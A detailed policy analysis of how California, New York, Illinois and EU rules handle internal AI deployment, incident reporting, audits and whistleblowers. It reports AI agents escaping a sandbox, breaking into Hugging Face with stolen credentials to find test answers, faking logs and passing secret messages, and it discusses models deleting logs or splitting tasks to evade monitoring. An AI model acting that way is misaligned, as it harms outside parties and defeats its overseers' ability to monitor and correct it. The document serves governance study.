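A developer can run a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models never leave the company. Staff often use these models with fewer safeguards than customers would get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which companies train to comply with any request and keep for their own research. An internal model may also be able to read and change the company's private code and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

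This access creates risks even if the model is never released. A malicious employee could ask a helpful-only model how to make a weapon. A model with wide permissions could switch off the software that monitors it. If a model helps to train its successor, a hidden fault could pass into later products. A law that applied only on release would not cover the first two risks and would address the third late, if at all.

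Developers increasingly use internal models for AI research. Kwon and Casper cite a report by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of internal code, and OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such work. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the signers claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research.

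### What voluntary frameworks covered

Most voluntary frameworks before 2026 concentrated on release, and METR's comparison gave internal use no heading of its own.

A few companies had rules that applied earlier. OpenAI already required safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, and its policy at the time ruled out training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that cross its thresholds for automating AI research. These rules applied only to very capable models, so they left much internal use to ordinary company practice.

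Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 is more specific. Its Risk Reports must cover at least those internal models that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic promises to publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of determining that it qualifies. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must consider whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable.

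The policy also has a threshold for sabotage. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first for models that AI companies use extensively themselves, because those models could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety.

Under these promises, the public can learn about a model it cannot use. The weak point is that the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself makes the determination, so a slow determination also delays publication.

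OpenAI's legally required framework from May 2026 covers internal models only in some cases. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment.

### Internal use as a subject of the framework

Two of the ten subjects that a mandated framework must cover deal with internal use. The broader one is how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The California Legislature specified that this includes risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and New York and Illinois copied the wording.

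Oversight mechanisms could include a person who approves code changes, a log of the model's actions, or a second model that reviews the first one's work. A model might get around them by deleting entries from the log or by splitting a forbidden task into steps that look harmless.

This subject applies however little the model is used, even if only five engineers have access to it. The adherence duty also makes it enforceable. If a company promises in its framework that a person will review every change an internal model makes to its own monitoring software, one unreviewed change breaks that promise and therefore the law, even if the company never releases the model and nobody is harmed.

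The subject is limited to catastrophic risk, however, so it does not directly cover the danger of a model speeding up research so much that the company can no longer test the resulting models properly. The developer would have to address this danger only through its possible catastrophic consequences, such as a later model that evades control.

The statutes also leave "internal use" undefined. Their definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a developer could argue that a model it is still testing is in development and not yet in use. This could matter a great deal, because the OpenAI agent that compromised Hugging Face escaped during an internal safety evaluation, according to a California State Assembly hearing paper. The argument seems weak, because running a model on a task is using it in the ordinary sense of the word, and courts must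 construe SB 53 liberally.

### When is internal use "extensive"?

The other subject is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The quoted words call for a review before some internal uses, not just before a release.

None of the three statutes defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long or how much the company uses a model, how closely it connects the model to other systems, or how much it relies on the results. These measures can conflict. Suppose 5,000 employees use one model to draft emails, while twelve researchers use another that can rewrite training code and start training runs overnight. By number of users, only the first model is used extensively, but the second is much more dangerous. A sensible definition would give most weight to what the model can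 do without a person's approval.

The timing of the review is also a problem, because a release happens on a particular day but internal use tends to grow gradually. One team might try a model in January, and three more might adopt it by March. By May it could be writing most of the company's code, although no manager decided to use it extensively. The statutes refer to a review as part of a decision, and when use grows this way, it is hard to say when the decision took place.

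A developer can solve both problems by stating in its framework what triggers a review. For example, it could promise a review before it lets any model start training runs unsupervised. The duty to follow its framework would then make that promise binding. California does not require this much precision. New York requires detail, which makes a vague framework harder to defend, and its new office can issue rules to implement the act. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such general power.

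### Confidential summaries for the state

California law also requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, by default every three months. This lets the state learn about dangerous models that the public may not know exist.

A developer can choose another schedule, and the states differ on who has the last word.

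| State | Who sets a schedule other than every three months? | Who can see the summaries? |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer, if the schedule is reasonable and it informs the office in writing | Staff with a specific need to know |
| New York | The developer requests it and the office must agree | Authorised staff, and other government bodies if the office chooses to share |
| Illinois | The developer proposes it and the agency must agree | Staff with a specific need to know |

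A California developer could therefore tell the office that it will report once a year. The Attorney General could argue that a year is not "reasonable" for models that change every week, but would have to persuade a court. In New York, the office could refuse, because the schedule requires its agreement. Illinois also requires agreement, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing on the enacted statute by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

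Even three months is a long time for an internal model. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, even though the company considered each change too small to disclose.

#### Must the developer assess anything?

Developers must send a summary of "any assessment", but it is unclear whether they must conduct one. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) takes the stricter view that large developers must conduct assessments of catastrophic risk. The framework rules give that view some support, because developers must describe how they go about "assessing and managing" the risk of internal use, and a developer that never assessed that risk would have little to describe.

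But the developer still decides how often to assess. If it commits in its framework to assessing every internal model monthly, it must do so and summarise the assessments for the state. If it commits to only one assessment a year, it could have nothing to report in three quarters out of four. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to tell the office that it made no assessments in a given period, so an official who receives nothing may not know whether the developer had nothing to report or ignored the law.

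The summaries may also reveal little. Kwon and Casper point out that developers need not send the underlying test data or explain their methods, so regulators largely have to accept the company's description. A dishonest description is still risky, because the ban on materially false statements covers confidential documents as well as public ones. But it would be hard to detect, because outside researchers cannot test an internal model and challenge what its developer wrote about it, as they can with a released one.

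The New York State Senate bill has a further gap because it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A public release will almost always reach New York, but if a company trained a model in Texas and used it only in California, New York's rules on internal use would not apply.

It is unclear when the summaries are first due in Illinois. The framework duty begins in 2028, but the Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill, as the Senate sent it to the House, gives no separate date for the summaries. They may therefore be due from 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect.

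#### What the public can see

All three states exempt the summaries from their public-records laws. California's legislators reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model escaped its monitoring, but a weaker one to withhold the number of developers that filed a summary or the number that reported a model above one of their own thresholds.

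SB 53 also limits sharing within government. It lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and other agencies, but it does not mention summaries about internal use. California's Attorney General, who enforces the act, may have to get those summaries from the developer. New York's office must consider sending them to that state's Attorney General where appropriate.

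As of December 2026, there appears to be no public account of California's first year of filings. A developer on the default schedule should have reported about three times by now if it had assessments to summarise, but outsiders do not know which developers have done so or whether any chose a longer interval. The first annual report from California's office, due on 1 January 2027, is unlikely to help, because its entry in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* covers only critical safety incidents. New York's annual reports, which start in 2028, could describe internal use in general terms, because they can include anything that state's office considers relevant to frontier model safety.

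Developers must issue public reports on new models only when they deploy them, so the reports do not fill this gap. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Letting ten business customers use a model therefore counts as deployment, even if nobody else can use it, but giving the model to an outside firm for testing does not.

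California officials have started to ask for more. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends transparency into automated AI research and a power to cap self-improving AI. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

### When do the EU Code's duties begin?

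The EU Code applies throughout a model's life, including before release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, so the framework can be due during training.

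The signatory then runs relatively light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points it chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training computation, or a change in who can use the model or which tools it has. The signatory may continue to develop or use the model only if it determines the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also report serious incidents at any stage.

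The most detailed duties are not due until a signatory puts the model on the market. By then, it must have completed a full risk assessment and must normally have given the AI Office a Model Report. The report has to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. This is much more informative about automated research than anything SB 53 requires, but the AI Office may receive it only after the company has used the model internally for months.

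The following timeline shows the difference for a hypothetical model that a company uses internally for six months.

| Event | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| February: a small team tests the finished model | The framework's rules on internal risk apply, if testing counts as use | Light tests at the chosen trigger points; the company may proceed only if risks are acceptable |
| March: 300 researchers start using it to write training code | The company follows its review process if this use is "extensive" | More light tests if wider access is a trigger |
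| June: internal use continues | Confidential summary of any internal risk assessment, on the default schedule | No routine report on the model |
| September: the company sells access to the public | Public transparency report | Full assessment and Model Report |

California's regulator could therefore hear about the model in June, three months before the AI Office receives its report. But the summary might be only a page long, and the European company would have had to judge the risks acceptable before it reached that point.

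The European duties may not apply at all if the company never sells access to the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question. The Act's duties on general-purpose models generally start when a company places a model on the market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point.

Kwon and Casper argue that the Act nevertheless covers most internal models that do operational work. One of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market once the company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying it for the company's own use. A model with tools and permission to change code would probably qualify as part of such a system. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should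 not cover the use of AI to speed up commercial model development.

Kwon and Casper's argument implies that the Model Report might be due when a company starts using a model internally, if that counts as placing it on the market. They do not draw this conclusion, and instead assume that the AI Office will mainly receive the general framework for a model that stays inside the company. On the stricter reading, the company in the timeline would owe its Model Report in March, before the 300 researchers started work.

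## What must regulators be told, and who checks the developer's account?

Voluntary frameworks let developers decide whether and when to inform a government about a dangerous model. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 policy to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. In its framework, Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model crossed a threshold and posed an unmitigated risk to the public. Neither company set a deadline, and no government could require the notice.

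Developers also chose their outside reviewers, and decided how long those reviewers could examine a model and which questions were off limits. A company that disliked a reviewer's terms could find another reviewer or do without one.

### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

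1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

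New York and Illinois use the same four. The first three require that harm has already happened, so only the fourth, which is also the hardest to apply, can give a state warning before anyone gets hurt.

Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but the statutes fine only large ones for failing to do so.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
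| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
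| First annual summary of incidents | January 2027 | 2028 | By January 2029 |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as how many days it allows. Suppose engineers find altered logs on 1 May. By 4 May they have good reason to think that a model altered them to hide something serious, and on 1 June they finish their investigation. In New York or Illinois the report is due on 7 May. In California the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 1 June, and report as late as 16 June.

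If people are in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, all three states cut the deadline to 24 hours and require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. But this rule applies only to critical safety incidents. If a model escapes and starts interfering with a hospital's equipment, but nobody has been hurt yet, the event is not an incident of the third kind. Unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth kind describes, the 24-hour rule may not apply when warning the hospital would help most.

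California's incident reports can be very short. The form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. It does not have to include the cause or how the developer will prevent another incident. Members of the public can use the same form, although the office may choose not to review their reports.

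#### Who can read the reports

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's office and Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that trade secrets may be removed even from the reports legislators receive.

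The public will have to rely on the annual summaries, which must be anonymous and aggregated. Anonymity is difficult with so few developers. If California received only one report in a year, almost any useful description of it would identify the company.

A federal reporting system could also replace the state ones. California's office may designate a federal rule or guidance document that is at least as strict, and a developer that follows it no longer has to report separately to the state. The federal rule need not require developers to send California anything, so the state might not learn of incidents at all. The New York State Senate bill avoids this by requiring developers that use the federal route to send New York copies of their reports at the same time.

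### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of these definitions. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the attack, largely from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It meant to keep the models in a sandbox, but they used a flaw in the one internal service with outside access to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly with stolen credentials, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its testing.

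METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered outside organisations' systems without permission, and Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these cases either.

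#### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a State Assembly hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. This is easy to confirm for three of the four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | No, because nobody died or was injured |
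| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, because there were no casualties and no known damage above $1 billion |
| Loss of control | No. OpenAI did lose control, but nobody died or was injured |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable |

The fourth kind has several conditions. The attack seems to meet the first, because an agent that fakes its own logs is using a deceptive technique against its developer's monitoring.

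The exception for evaluations is less clear. KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour is deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. The exception better fits an earlier case, in which a version of Anthropic's Mythos broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to do so. Even in that case, the model went further than the researcher had asked.

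The last condition is that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that agents looking for test answers were nowhere near killing 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. California could reply that the agents escaped, hid what they were doing and broke into another company, and that a catastrophic cyberattack would need the same abilities. SB 53 does not explain how large an increase must be to count as "material", or what baseline to measure it from.

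Snow's answer is plainly right for the first three kinds and debatable for the fourth. He gave it before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing a report "may" amend it, but the law has no procedure for reopening an incident the developer never reported.

The developer first decides whether an event is reportable, and it has no duty to tell the state about events it decides are not. Officials therefore cannot review the borderline cases. California learned of the Hugging Face attack because the two companies disclosed it. New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would not have helped, because those states define a reportable event the same way.

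#### The criticism and the replies

In July, shortly after the attack, State Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but thought more work remained. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because several conditions could trigger a report.

The text of SB 1047 partly supports him. It would have required developers to report some incidents within 72 hours even if nobody was injured, for example if a model acted without a user's request or a developer's controls failed critically. But the incident would have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument that the attack was not serious enough.

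Governor Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill, and that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Office of Emergency Services said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, since the state would gain little from reports of every phishing email at Anthropic. But it isn't hard to distinguish attacks carried out by a company's models from attacks on the company itself.

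OpenAI has proposed wording that does this. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the amendments the company requested in August would define serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would probably not cover the case of another OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, because that model does not seem to have broken into anyone else's systems. The proposal may be too narrow, since an escape that harms no outsider is still a useful warning.

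In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Singer and colleagues also say California still needs better reporting of serious incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

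### New York's register of developers

New York gave its new office inside the Department of Financial Services more tools than California's office has. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out what the statement must contain:

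- the company's names and addresses;
- its main owners, meaning anyone with at least 5% of a privately held company or 50% of a publicly traded one;
- three people whom officials can contact.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially.

The rule that forbids a company to operate without filing a statement works more like a business register than a licensing system. The statement does not describe any model's abilities or safeguards, and the act does not let the office reject one because a model is dangerous. Officials can use the filing to find out quickly whom to call when they receive an alarming report. The office must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, which California does not have. Outsiders can use the list to see which companies accept that the law covers them.

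The fees give the office income that grows with its costs. If it spent $4 million a year and eight developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000. The act uses the term "pro rata" without specifying whether the shares are equal or depend on a company's size. The $1,000 daily fine for operating without a statement comes to $365,000 a year. That could be less than the fee, but a developer fined this way would still owe the fee and could face other penalties.

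The office's most important tool is its power to add reporting and publication requirements by rule. The act gives examples, including follow-up information after a critical safety incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office, but does not limit the office to them. The office could therefore probably require developers to report escapes and break-ins that injure nobody. A developer might challenge such a rule by arguing that legislators had already chosen which incidents to cover, but the act's broad wording would make that challenge difficult, though not hopeless.

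Even with these powers, the office will depend heavily on what developers send it. The act does not expressly let it inspect a model or search a company's records.

Illinois copied the disclosure statement and the cost-sharing, but requires developers to renew the statement every year.

### Illinois's independent audit

Illinois is the only state that requires a developer to hire someone else to check its account. A large developer must commission an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The requirement was not very controversial among legislators. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the House passed the bill by 110 votes to none.

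The Illinois General Assembly text addresses the most obvious ways to get a favorable audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety.

The developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and forbidding notes or copies. These rules make sense for a document about how a model could help build a weapon. A company could also use them to make an audit slow and unpleasant, although the auditor could describe the problem in its report.

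In that report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The report must describe the auditor's methods, list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature.

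Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which the state also receives. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still make the permitted redactions, so the auditor may see much more than the regulator. The Attorney General could presumably demand the original in an investigation, since the developer must keep it for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

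The developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Qualified auditors may also be scarce, since Latham & Watkins expects that accounting firms will often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal auditing experience or sufficient independence. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early.

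The audit also covers less of the act than most summaries imply. The auditor checks compliance with "this Section", which contains the rules on frameworks, public reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor who finds an unreported incident has no clear duty to mention it unless the company also broke its own framework's procedures for responding to incidents.

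#### Following a framework or having a good one

An auditor can find that a developer followed its framework perfectly without finding that its models are safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 20 questions about biological weapons and release it if it gets fewer than 15 right. The auditor confirms that staff asked the questions, counted correctly and kept the records. The developer passes the audit, even if the questions were too easy to show whether the model could help a terrorist.

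To judge whether the framework itself is adequate, a reviewer would have to ask whether the questions measure the right ability, whether 15 is a sensible limit, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. The Illinois auditor has no duty to assess any of this, and its recommendations concern how to improve the developer's compliance, not the framework. The third-party assessments that a framework must discuss come closer to a judgement of adequacy, but the developer decides how many to commission, if any.

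Compliance audits are still useful. There is little point in debating whether the tests a company describes are the right ones until somebody confirms that the company runs them. An audit could also expose an empty framework, because a report confirming compliance with a few trivial promises would show readers how little the company had promised.

The METR and Redwood investigation shows how a company can limit an outside review by setting its scope. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how effectively it had responded. They could establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner. An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to the relevant records but might not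 answer that question either, because if OpenAI had followed a weak procedure, the auditor would record that it had complied.

Other governments are considering outside checks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers, and that a new Virginia law requires a study of the same idea. Licensing would let the government remove an auditor that was too lenient. In California, SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but SB 53 does not. Wiener has predicted that the requirement could return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

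### Employees who report problems

Employees can know things that no report or audit contains. SB 53 therefore protects employees from retaliation, but only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who builds a chatbot's user interface and overhears that the safety team skipped a test.

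SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees of every kind who report legal violations. It adds protection for covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The table shows how the two laws apply when someone with reasonable cause for concern reports to California's Attorney General.

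| Who reports what | Protected by SB 53? | Protected by the general law? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety tester reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires | Yes | Yes |
| A product engineer reports the same thing | No | Yes |
| A safety tester reports a grave catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Yes | No |
| A product engineer reports the same danger | No | No |
| A contractor who tests models reports either | Probably not | Probably not |

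The fourth row is the most worrying because SB 53 leaves so much dangerous conduct lawful. A company with a weak framework may be able to release a risky model legally, and an engineer who objects may have no protection. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

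Employees who qualify get substantial protection. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

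SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues. It does not mention journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's incident reports. Illinois added its emergency agency to the list and amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports that a developer has violated the new law.

New York's act has no whistleblower section, but this may matter less than it seems because the state's general Labor Law already protects workers, including many independent contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A product engineer in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California.

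Whistleblowers can also alert a state to events that fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. A covered employee who saw agents escaping in May could have gone to California's Attorney General before anyone was injured, provided she reasonably believed that the agents posed a specific and substantial catastrophic danger.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

European law gives the regulator much more information than American law does. The AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk. A signatory of the EU Code then sends the AI Office its full framework and a detailed Model Report. American regulators mostly get what the company publishes, plus confidential summaries about internal use.

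The Code also covers more incidents. Its deadlines depend on what the model helped to cause, and run from when the company learns of the model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

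Some of these deadlines are longer than New York's 72 hours, but after the first report the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The reports must cover the incident's causes and the company's response, which California's short form does not require.

The Hugging Face attack fits the second category well, since models carried out a cyberattack on another company. A signatory would probably have had five days to report it, without having to show that someone was injured or that catastrophic risk had increased. But at least one of the models was unreleased, and it is unsettled how far the AI Act covers models before they reach the market. The attack also happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to punish a company for not reporting.

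The Code also normally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search and cannot find a suitable evaluator. Signatories choose the evaluators, but the AI Office can read the results, demand more documents and run its own tests on the model. The Office can therefore question whether a company's tests were good enough, while an Illinois auditor need only confirm that the company carried them out.

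## Which developers must now have a framework that had none?

California's SB 53 probably forced very few companies, and perhaps none, to write a safety framework from scratch. The Brookings explainer *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the act covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five had a voluntary framework before the act took effect, and so did Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, the other companies most likely to be covered.

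### Who had one, and who did not

Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted a framework after Anthropic did. This matches METR's December 2025 list, where the eleven are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

That list still lacked six of the original Seoul signatories, including IBM and Mistral AI. It also lacked several well-known developers that had not signed at Seoul, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

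Most companies that had no framework are not required to have one under the American laws, because they fail one of two tests for coverage. Two of the first documents written for SB 53 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both already had voluntary frameworks for more than two years.

### Computing power and revenue

The tests concern a developer's computing power and its group's revenue, and the three states use the same figures.

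| Largest training run | Group revenue last year | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million | Everything, including a framework |
| Above 10^26 operations | $500 million or less | A basic transparency report with each new frontier model, incident reports, and no false statements about catastrophic risk |
| 10^26 operations or fewer | Any amount | None of these |

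IBM is an example of the bottom row. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a model's main training run as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token times the number of tokens in its training data. IBM trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.0, from 2024, on about 12 trillion tokens. That makes roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1/170 of the act's threshold. Although IBM has annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, it has no obligations under California's act unless it has since trained a vastly larger model.

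The middle row covers well-funded start-ups. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations takes about 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for four months, which costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company can raise that much from investors before it has any customers. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, had raised around $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that can train a frontier model without having to say how it tests for catastrophic risk.

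Legislators added the revenue test to spare smaller start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the Assembly's account of the amendments shows that they raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, since a start-up with no sales can train the same model as Google. In the findings at the start of the act, as held in AGORA, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may need further legislation later.

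The test is also based on the previous calendar year's revenue. A start-up that takes in $200 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not need a framework until 1 January 2028, even though it may have spent most of 2027 selling one of the most capable models in the world.

#### Whose revenue counts?

The $500 million threshold includes revenue from a developer's affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the duty by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. Google DeepMind's own revenue is irrelevant because Alphabet controls the company.

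Investors are a harder case. The law firm Steptoe's briefing *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns that affiliates could include "major investors". SB 53 defines an affiliate by control, so this is true of only some investors. A large technology company that owns 60% of a start-up and appoints its board almost certainly controls it. One that owns 15% and has no board seat probably does not, even if it supplies all the start-up's chips. Between those cases, a start-up might have to work out whether an investor's veto over its budget amounts to control before it knows whether it needs a framework.

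An acquisition can make a small frontier developer subject to the framework requirement. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys one in July, the combined group had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. On the most natural reading of SB 53, which does not mention a grace period, the start-up must then have a framework immediately.

### Foreign and open-weight developers

The two tests apply regardless of nationality, so a Chinese or Emirati company that passes both is a large frontier developer, just as OpenAI is. Many foreign companies have fallen short on computation. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, competed with the best American models of its day. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the American threshold. DeepSeek and its rivals have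 since built larger models, but outsiders can only estimate their size.

Unlike New York's act, SB 53 does not expressly require a model to have a link to the state. A foreign company that crosses the threshold could still argue that California has no jurisdiction over it if it has no customers, staff or servers there. That argument would be much weaker if Californians used the company's app every day. Even then, the Attorney General might win a judgment but be unable to collect the money.

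Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer either. If Meta releases a frontier model for anyone to download, it must publish the same transparency report as for a model it keeps on its own servers. But open weights complicate New York's geographical limit. A bank in Manhattan could download a Chinese company's model and run it on its own computers. The model would then be operating in New York, though its developer might not know it.

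The bank would not become a frontier developer, and neither would a company that retrained the model to remove its safeguards. The California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the law's definition, which covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. Someone who downloads a finished model and adds a little training has not used that much, however much the original developer used. CSIS points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only model developers, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Someone can therefore remove a downloaded model's safeguards without anyone having to tell the state about the altered version.

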